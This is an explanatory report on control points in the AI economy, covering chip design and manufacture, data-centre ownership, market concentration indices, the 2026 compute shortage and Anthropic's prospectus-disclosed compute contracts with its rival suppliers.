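# Control over compute, protocols and prices in the AI economy

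## How control of chips, interfaces and prices can shut people out

Advanced artificial intelligence reaches its users through a long chain of suppliers. Some companies design and make the specialised chips, some own the data centres that house them, and some build the AI models that run on them. Others own the shops, banks and office programs that an AI system has to reach to get things done. Several links have only a handful of suppliers, and at least one has a single supplier. A choke point is a supply, interface or permission that many actors need and few control, with no quick substitute. Whoever controls one can decide who gets advanced AI, how much they get, and on what conditions.

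Researchers who study catastrophic risk are interested in choke points because AI may come to do much of the work that economies, armies and governments depend on. A small group that controlled access to AI might then gain power over everyone else that voters, courts and competitors could not undo. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect unequal access to AI to shape how power is distributed in society, though they do not present any outcome as inevitable.

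### From the chip factory to the finished task

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop asks an AI assistant to find a haulier for a pallet of chairs, book the delivery, pay for it and enter the cost in the shop's accounts. The job may take a few minutes, but it relies on equipment that other companies began to design and build years earlier.

An AI developer first needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games and do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI and gross margins above 70%. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software environment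 in which most developers program such chips, so a buyer who switches to another supplier usually has to rework software too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own chips, but other companies can typically use them only through the designer's cloud service, if at all.

Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays manufacturers, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips relied on TSMC technology. TSMC buys machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nikon and Canon also make chip-printing machines, but neither has got this technology to work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the memory, and another small group of companies sells the design software. Any of these firms can turn a buyer away or make it wait. Governments can do the same through export controls,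 which require a licence before a technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.

The finished chips go into data centres. The largest owners in the US, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An owner can use its chips for its own products or rent them to others, by the hour or for years at a time. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now also rents out chips on a large scale. In late November 2026 it was asking $10 to $12 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in its smaller clusters, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Like any landlord, an owner can decline to sign a lease, or let one run out and rent the chips to somebody else.

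The most capable AI models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them at great expense. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing shows that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A developer may sell its model to everyone, sell it only to some customers, or keep it for its own use.

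The furniture shop probably never deals with the developer. Its assistant may well come from a smaller software firm that rents a model through an API, an interface through which one program uses another. Each time the assistant needs the model, it sends text over the API and gets text back, and the developer charges by the token. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, define a token as a small piece of text or other data that a model processes; Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales in tokens. Harder tasks use more tokens, and developers usually charge more per token for better models. The software firm may instead buy access through a hyperscaler's marketplace. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes this way, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent Anthropic the chips. The same company can therefore refuse to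 rent chips to the developer or refuse to sell the software firm access to the model.

A model needs other software around it before it can book a lorry. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. The model proposes a step, such as a search for hauliers, and the agent's software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the job is finished or stuck. Sharp and colleagues stress that access to a model does not guarantee access to a working agent, because the surrounding software is new and complicated and few companies supply it well. The agent's maker charges a subscription or a usage fee. It can close the shop's account and chooses which outside services its agent will work with.

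The last link is the outside software: the haulier's booking system, the bank and the accounting program. An agent can connect to these systems more easily if both sides follow a protocol, a shared set of technical rules that lets programs from different makers work together. Email protocols, for example, let a message pass between two companies' mail programs. Without a shared protocol, the agent's maker has to build a separate connection to every service. But even with one, the bank or the haulier can still turn away an agent that follows every technical rule. Sharp and colleagues therefore count software platforms and financial institutions, along with cloud providers, among the gatekeepers of what agents can do.

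The shop owner pays an assistant company, a haulier and a bank, and part of her subscription to the assistant goes to suppliers in California, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Any one of these companies could stop her delivery, but she has a contract with very few of them.

### Why one more user costs money

A company that has written a word processor can supply another customer for almost nothing. It may still charge a high price, but it never runs out of copies. An AI model, by contrast, has to run afresh for every request. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) distinguishes training, a one-time fixed cost, from running the trained model, a marginal cost that recurs with every use. Each answer occupies chips for a time, and chips at full load cannot take on anyone else's work.

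Anthropic spent $2.4 billion to serve tokens to its customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn. That is about 15 cents for each dollar of sales. A supplier with margins like these and spare chips has a strong reason to take on more customers. It turns them away or limits them when chips run short or when it has a motive other than making the sale.

Chips run short because nobody can add capacity quickly. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them from delivery, whether they fly full or empty. An airline with more passengers than seats also can't get another plane the same day, except at a very high price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at rates well above those in its long-term contracts,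 and its quarterly operating profit turned into a loss. The average cost of serving a customer can therefore be low while the cost of the next block of capacity is high.

A supplier whose data centres are full can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or choose which customers to serve. In 2026 Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not provide as much computing capacity as Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark. Both companies declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, Meta could not buy all the AI it was willing to pay for, despite being one of the richest companies in the world.

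Large suppliers also have a cost advantage. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. With only a few users, the chip spends most of its time fetching, but with many users at once, one fetch serves them all. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates the effect for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them under the terms of its licence. A buyer with a single eight-chip server uses under 1% of the computing power it has paid for. In a large, busy cluster, the cost per token falls roughly 80-fold. In the paper's words, scale "resolves the utilization problem but concentrates the market". A firm can escape its supplier by running a free model on its own machine, but it may pay far more per token than the supplier does.

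A chip shortage can ease within months as new data centres open. In November 2026 rents for Nvidia's top chips, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10%, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026)). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden overhang of supply. For most of the year, though, AI labs and hyperscalers with easy access to finance had tied up nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, and newcomers who wanted chips for a shorter period found little on offer. Musk responded to the data by saying that rents were falling for clusters of under 5,000 chips but still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast internal links. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX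 rents out chips, but it was also trying to rent some from others at the time. ASML's position is much harder to erode than a chip shortage because it rests on a technology that its competitors have failed to reproduce.

### Price, rules and refusal

Someone who cannot get the AI they need may face any of three obstacles, and the remedy depends on which it is.

A customer is priced out when a good enough model is on sale but the customer cannot afford to use it as much as it needs. The furniture shop may find that a cheap plan answers questions well but stops after a few bookings, while a plan that could handle every delivery costs more than the clerk's time it would save. Large firms feel the pressure too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that American companies had reached their "sticker shock" phase by June 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam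 Altman, called worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

A technical or contractual rule can shut out a customer who has the money. Suppose a shop owner's AI agent tries to book a delivery, but the haulier's website requires visitors to pass a test that only humans can complete, or its terms forbid bookings by automated software. The shop has an account in good standing, and the haulier would gladly take the same order if the owner typed it in herself, but her agent can't place it unless the rule changes.

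Refusal to supply is a supplier's decision not to sell to a customer who is willing to pay. For example, a start-up that builds a delivery-planning assistant might apply for access to the API of a developer that sells a similar product, and the developer might refuse. The start-up could not get access by paying more or correcting its application.

These distinctions are less clear in real cases. A price that no customer could pay amounts to a refusal, and a cap on use is a refusal to supply anything above the cap. Motives are even harder to judge from outside. Google's limit on Meta's use of Gemini fits a shortage better than an attempt to hold back a competitor in advertising and AI. According to the same report, several other Google clients also faced restrictions, though Meta was hit particularly hard. But a shortage wouldn't rule out the other motive, because Google would still have to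 choose which customers to restrict.

### Five questions to ask of every case

People can easily read too much into a story about one company cutting off another. The answers to five questions determine whether the story is evidence of real power.

1. Who holds the choke point? It is often not the company that delivers the bad news. An assistant that slows down at busy hours may do so because its maker has hit a limit at the model developer, which may in turn be waiting for a data centre.

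2. What substitute exists? It has to be good enough for the task. Meta had relied on Gemini because it outperformed Meta's own Llama models, and the cap would have hurt more had Muse Spark not been there to take over some of the work. A chip factory that loses access to ASML's most advanced machines has nowhere else to go.

3. How long does switching take? An advanced chip factory takes years to build, and large blocks of compute need a year or more of notice. A shop can cancel one assistant and subscribe to another in an afternoon, although it may then spend weeks finding out what the new one gets wrong. A substitute that arrives after the customer has gone out of business is of no use to it.

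4. Who bears the cost of exclusion? Meta used Gemini to remove scams and harmful content, so a cap that delayed this work could have harmed people who had never heard of the contract. Sharp and colleagues expect those with the fewest alternatives to depend most heavily on agents, which would leave them the most exposed when a service fails or a supplier withdraws it.

5. Who can overrule the holder? A court, a competition authority or a legislature might, and so might a clause in the contract. The OECD reports that competition enforcement in AI computing has been limited so far in its member countries, with some investigations under way. Where the holder is itself a government that has forbidden a sale, a competition authority is of little help, and the excluded buyer has to look to the courts, the legislature or a supplier in another country.

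## Who owns the world's AI chips

The five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI systems. Google alone had about 25%. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, and their share had shrunk over time.

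AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh generation of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Google held around 5 million, almost 4 million of them in TPUs.

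Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It may have changed since, because the stock of chips grows so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its findings up to November 2026, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If that pace held, chip companies sold about as much computing power in the first nine months of 2026 as in all earlier years. The collection also includes an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures describe where the chips are rather than who owns them, so they don't update the 71%. An American hyperscaler's data centre in Europe counts towards the hyperscalers' share of ownership but not towards the American share by location.

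### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Few companies disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI mostly uses reported revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia told investors repeatedly in 2025 that large cloud companies brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts had estimated how that half was split. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and that Meta, the second-largest buyer, bought 224,000.

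Epoch AI checked its estimates of buyers' shares of Nvidia's data-centre sales against what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI spending boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

Big buyers also pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip, so their share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of its chips. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* at 10%, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 6% more chips. Epoch AI then runs the model many times with randomly varied inputs to get a range around each estimate.

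The method is simpler for chips that a company designs for itself. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. For most of its chip sales ranges, the high end is about twice the low end, so a gap of a few percentage points between two owners means little. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%.

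The "just over 5%" for China excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower figure comes from indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The median would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's. This agrees with the estimate from customs records. Even at the top of the range, China's total share would be well below Google's.

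Rented capacity is also missing from the Chinese figure, because Epoch AI counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company. Some Chinese companies rented advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which US rules still allowed in early 2026. Ownership figures also understate the computing power available to OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million, less than a third of what its parent company owned. Google rents out much of the rest or uses it for products such as search and advertising.

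The word "own" is used loosely here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against using its figures to value a company's assets, because outside investors own part of some data centres and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle reportedly bought. The data centre belongs at least partly to the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, and OpenAI has no known stake in it. In a dispute with Oracle, OpenAI's claim to the chips would depend on its contract.

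### The layers above the data centre

Upstream of the data centre, ASML has 100% of the market for extreme-ultraviolet machines. TSMC manufactured 99% of advanced AI chips in 2024, though its share may have changed since.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Manufacturers mount the processor and the stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, when the industry could make more processors than it could package or equip with memory. TSMC makes the processors and also does much of the packaging.

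Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest AI chip designers, according to *Ranked*, Voronoi's chart of AI chip sales. Google shipped 976,000 (about 21.6%), AMD 226,000 (5%), Amazon 221,000 (5%) and Huawei 132,000 (3%). Nvidia's share is lower here than the OECD's figure of 80% or more, mainly because the OECD counts only GPUs, which leaves out Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

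Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all draw on the same global supply of advanced processor manufacturing, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI tracks how much of it goes to each company. A company that designs a chip as good as Nvidia's still has to find someone to package it, and may be bidding against Nvidia for packaging capacity.

### Why buyers stay with Nvidia

Nvidia's software makes it harder for customers to switch to other chips. Many AI developers work in a general framework such as PyTorch and seldom write CUDA code themselves. But the framework runs the heavy calculations through small, fast routines that Nvidia and its users have spent years tuning for Nvidia's chips. A team that switches has to replace the routines that don't work on the new chip, check that its models still give the right results, and then tune everything again for speed.

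Most of the work of moving off CUDA costs the same however many chips the team buys. Suppose it takes $20 million of engineers' time. For a buyer of 500,000 chips, that is $40 per chip, which a small discount would cover. For a buyer of 500 chips, it is $40,000 per chip, about the price of the chip itself. So switching should be much harder for small customers to justify than for large ones.

Actual purchases fit this fairly well. Anthropic, a huge customer, uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google and Amazon both considered offering AMD's chips to their cloud customers but decided against it because demand was weak. Nvidia also remains the default in research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that AI papers mention, still ranks it first. Software is only part of the explanation. Nvidia's chips are also very good,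 and researchers might choose them even if switching took no effort.

Scarcity also gives Nvidia influence, because when customers want more chips than it can deliver, it decides who gets them first. A cloud company that receives a new chip months before its competitors can sign up customers who want the newest hardware, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks that hyperscalers may get new chips early, but that at least some neoclouds do too. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and CoreWeave is the largest. Nvidia invests directly in some of them, which Epoch AI explains as an effort to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. The evidence that Nvidia favours certain customers in deliveries is much weaker than the evidence for these investments.

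Google has done the most to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Its own TPU chips make up most of its computing power, while Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips of their own. Google has also begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million. SemiAnalysis also argued that customers gain from adopting TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because a buyer with a real alternative can get better terms from Nvidia.

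But Google still buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers. By August 2024 it had ordered about 400,000 of one Blackwell model for roughly $15 billion. Its cloud customers ask for them, and Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who says Google doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Amazon's chips weaken Nvidia less than Google's do. Trainium made up only 5% of the shipments in late 2025, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips.

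TPU shipments rose steeply in 2026. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and delivers them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. But if total shipments doubled in the nine months after the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend, they reached about 9 million that quarter, and Google's share was about 22%, almost the same as before.

Broadcom's results suggest further growth. Its quarterly revenue from AI chips rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). In CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describes the newest TPU as comparable or superior to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip, but he is not a neutral judge because his company sells the TPU. Broadcom has also started to ship OpenAI's first chip. Nvidia's largest customers are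 thus acquiring alternatives, but several of these come through Broadcom.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while four with 10% each add 400 in total. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

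For data-centre ownership, if Google holds 25% and the other four hyperscalers split 45% equally, each of the four has 11.25%. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of percentage shares, Google contributes 625 points and the others about 127 each, so the five companies together contribute roughly 1,130.

The real split is less even. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta at 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about 11.5% of the total. In its estimates for 2025, Epoch AI assumed that Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent on Nvidia's chips in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1. All three rely mainly on Nvidia, so this ratio suggests about 17% for Microsoft and 6% for Oracle. The hyperscalers together hold 71% of the total, which leaves about 11.5% for Amazon. With these approximate shares, the five hyperscalers contribute about 1,215 points. CoreWeave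 and SpaceX add fewer than 30, and the many smaller owners add hardly any.

An error in the split would not change the result much. Even if Microsoft were as big as Google, and Amazon and Oracle shared the little that remained, the five would contribute only about 1,430.

For chip design, Nvidia's 65.5% share alone contributes 65.5², or 4,290 points, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Google adds 467 points and the other three designers together add under 60, for a total of about 4,820.

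| Layer | Approximate shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC 99% (its own figure, 2024) | about 9,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of it | at least 3,333 if they supply all of it |
| Chip design, late 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | about 4,820 |
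| Data-centre ownership, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Meta 11.5%, Amazon 11.5%, Oracle 6%, others 29% | about 1,250 |

The tightest choke points are therefore well upstream of the data centre. An AI developer that Microsoft turns away can try Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave. A cloud company that Nvidia turns away can try AMD or perhaps Google, but it would have to rework its software and disappoint customers who wanted Nvidia. A chip designer that TSMC turns away has almost no alternative, and TSMC itself has only one supplier for its most advanced machines.

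Replacing Nvidia chips with custom chips such as Google's TPUs makes chip design less concentrated, but it doesn't reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC or ASML. Chip design would also remain highly concentrated if Google's share rose to 40%, Nvidia's fell to 45%, and three other companies had 5% each. The index would drop from 4,820 to 3,700, still about twice the threshold.

The low figure for data centres warrants some caution, because the index depends on how the market is defined and a large part of the computing power in the table is not for rent. Meta, for example, has no cloud business. Without Meta, the other four hyperscalers contribute about 1,380 points. Excluding the chips that Google and Amazon keep for their own products could raise or lower the figure further, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many of those there are.

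### Companies that appear in several layers

A separate index for each layer also hides the links between layers. The OECD found high barriers to entry throughout AI computing, often with only a few suppliers in each layer. It also found that companies increasingly operate in several layers and hold stakes in one another.

Google is the clearest example of vertical integration, the combination of several stages of production in one company. It designs chips, owns more computing power than anyone else, rents some of it out, and develops frontier models that compete with its cloud customers' models. In the table it has 21.6% of one market and 25% of another, and neither share alone would alarm a competition authority. But a model developer that leaves Google's cloud for its own data centre may end up buying Google's TPUs while competing with Gemini for customers.

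Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds are harder to judge. Each neocloud that survives with Nvidia's money makes data centre ownership less concentrated, which helps anyone who wants to rent computing power. It also gives Nvidia another customer with a strong reason not to buy from Google or AMD. Nvidia, which dominates chip design, is therefore partly responsible for the low concentration index for data centres.

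The OECD is concerned that a strong company could bundle products in a way that disadvantages competitors. A chip supplier might, for instance, offer scarce chips on better terms to customers who also buy its networking equipment. The OECD also warns of partnerships and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. These deals can be too small to trigger merger notification rules. Once a layer matures and its products become interchangeable, the few remaining suppliers may find it easier to collude.

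The OECD thinks authorities should watch for these risks, but it doesn't claim that any company has broken the law. It recommends that authorities hire people who understand the technology, make merger rules flexible enough to cover purchases of young competitors, and examine partnerships between companies in different layers for signs that they shut competitors out. These measures wouldn't create a competitor to ASML, but they might stop a company with power over chips from gaining the same power over data centres.

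### The shortage of 2026

In spring 2026, having a choice of cloud providers did little to help renters of AI chips, because all the providers were full. The rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz. CoreWeave reportedly raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Tunguz was passing on other people's reports on his blog, but Epoch AI also found that GPU rental prices across the industry had risen by about 30% between the start of the year and May.

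CoreWeave's longer contracts probably hurt small customers more than its higher prices did. A start-up that could previously get the chips it needed with a one-year, $1 million commitment now had to commit $3.6 million over three years. It also had to predict how much computing power it would need in 2029, which few start-ups can do.

Large companies ran short too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and giving up some projects for lack of compute. Yet Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the shortage, because both were buying capacity faster than the industry could add it. The five best-supplied frontier developers probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's total and grew a third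 faster than that total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a simple illustration, and it depends on both companies finding the money.

In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better hardware helped meet some of that demand. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because agents also benefit from faster memory and better links between chips, which H100-equivalents don't capture.

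Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents were still up on the year in late November, while token prices had fallen. This is awkward for a company that rents chips to sell tokens, since its main cost rises as its product gets cheaper. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hyperscalers can absorb the resulting losses for longer than start-ups can.

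By then the chip market had begun to weaken. Rents for Nvidia's top chips fell 10% in November as SpaceX cut its asking price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups had more servers than they could use. SpaceX's price was still far above the $4.08 of the spring, though the two are not strictly comparable, because Blackwell is a family of chips and rents vary with contract length and cluster size. A start-up that signed for three years in the spring might even profit by subletting its chips if it finds a tenant before rents fall much further.

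## Anthropic's contracts to rent computing power from its rivals

Anthropic rents nearly all the computing power behind its Claude models, and its main suppliers also sell AI models. Most of the rental terms became public in autumn 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares in the United States and had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The shares went on sale at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November.

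Anthropic put its future commitments, mostly for computing, at $895.4 billion in the version of 2 November and at $900.9 billion eight days later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic signed many of these deals in a hurry after demand for two of its agents, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

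### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table gives the terms for four suppliers. The sums and dates for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which took them from the amended prospectus. The SpaceX terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. The capacity figures, from the investment firm InterCapital, are the electric power in gigawatts (GW) that the chips and their buildings can draw.

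| Supplier | Chips and capacity | Length | Sum | Rights to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs; about 3.5 GW in a deal with Google and Broadcom | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | Trainium; up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right; Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
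| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Only for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs; about 325,000 in June 2026, before the deal grew | May 2026 into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side, on 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

Google, Broadcom and Anthropic did not give a price when they announced their joint deal in April, so the $121.3 billion may not correspond exactly to the 3.5 GW. Anthropic also expects more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this amount out of its table of obligations.

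The first three sums are minimums and the fourth is a maximum. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums together come to about $34 billion a year. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered all the computing power, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than the other three contracts' minimums combined, and the SpaceX contract is the one that either side can end soonest.

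Anthropic has also begun to lease chips in data centres dedicated to its use, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

### The SpaceX deal

By October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged their deal to the present $3.1 billion a month. Many reports give the June 2026 terms, which were $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Those terms work out at roughly $5.27 per chip per hour for about 325,000 GPUs running around the clock.

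They also postponed the earliest date for giving notice. Under the June terms, either company could give notice after three months. Under the new terms, the fixed period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for the other, so with 90 days' notice SpaceX could withdraw all the capacity by the end of June 2027. From December until then, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion. Most of the $120.5 billion therefore depends on both companies continuing the agreements.

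Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Because the exit clause is open to both sides, SpaceX can threaten to leave and ask for more money if chip rents rise, and Anthropic can do the same to get a discount if they fall. Rents fell in November, which helps Anthropic, but the first fixed period had not yet ended.

### Revenue, compute and losses

Anthropic's compute costs and revenue have both grown fast, and the ratio between them has varied a lot within a year.

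| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | about 70 cents |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| First half | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55 cents |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter. The third-quarter figures come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

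Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says*, cites a Reuters report that $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through bonds that could convert into its shares. When the shares gained value, so did the bonds, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months.

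Operating results leave out such revaluations, so they are a better measure of the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The compute was a real expense, but the donation charges involved no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

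Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the first half's compute bill went on serving customers. This fits Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving tokens, which is 27% of the $8.9 billion compute bill. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion went on research and development. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research and development exceeds the entire compute bill, so it presumably includes salaries and other costs. If a supplier cut Anthropic off, the company could cut its research first and keep serving customers for a while, but this would delay its next models, which a supplier with competing models might not mind.

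### Suppliers that own shares and sell competing models

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models to their cloud customers and use those models in their own work. They also sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the three might "prioritize their own compute needs." A supplier can also see how much compute Anthropic orders and when, which could help the supplier plan its own products.

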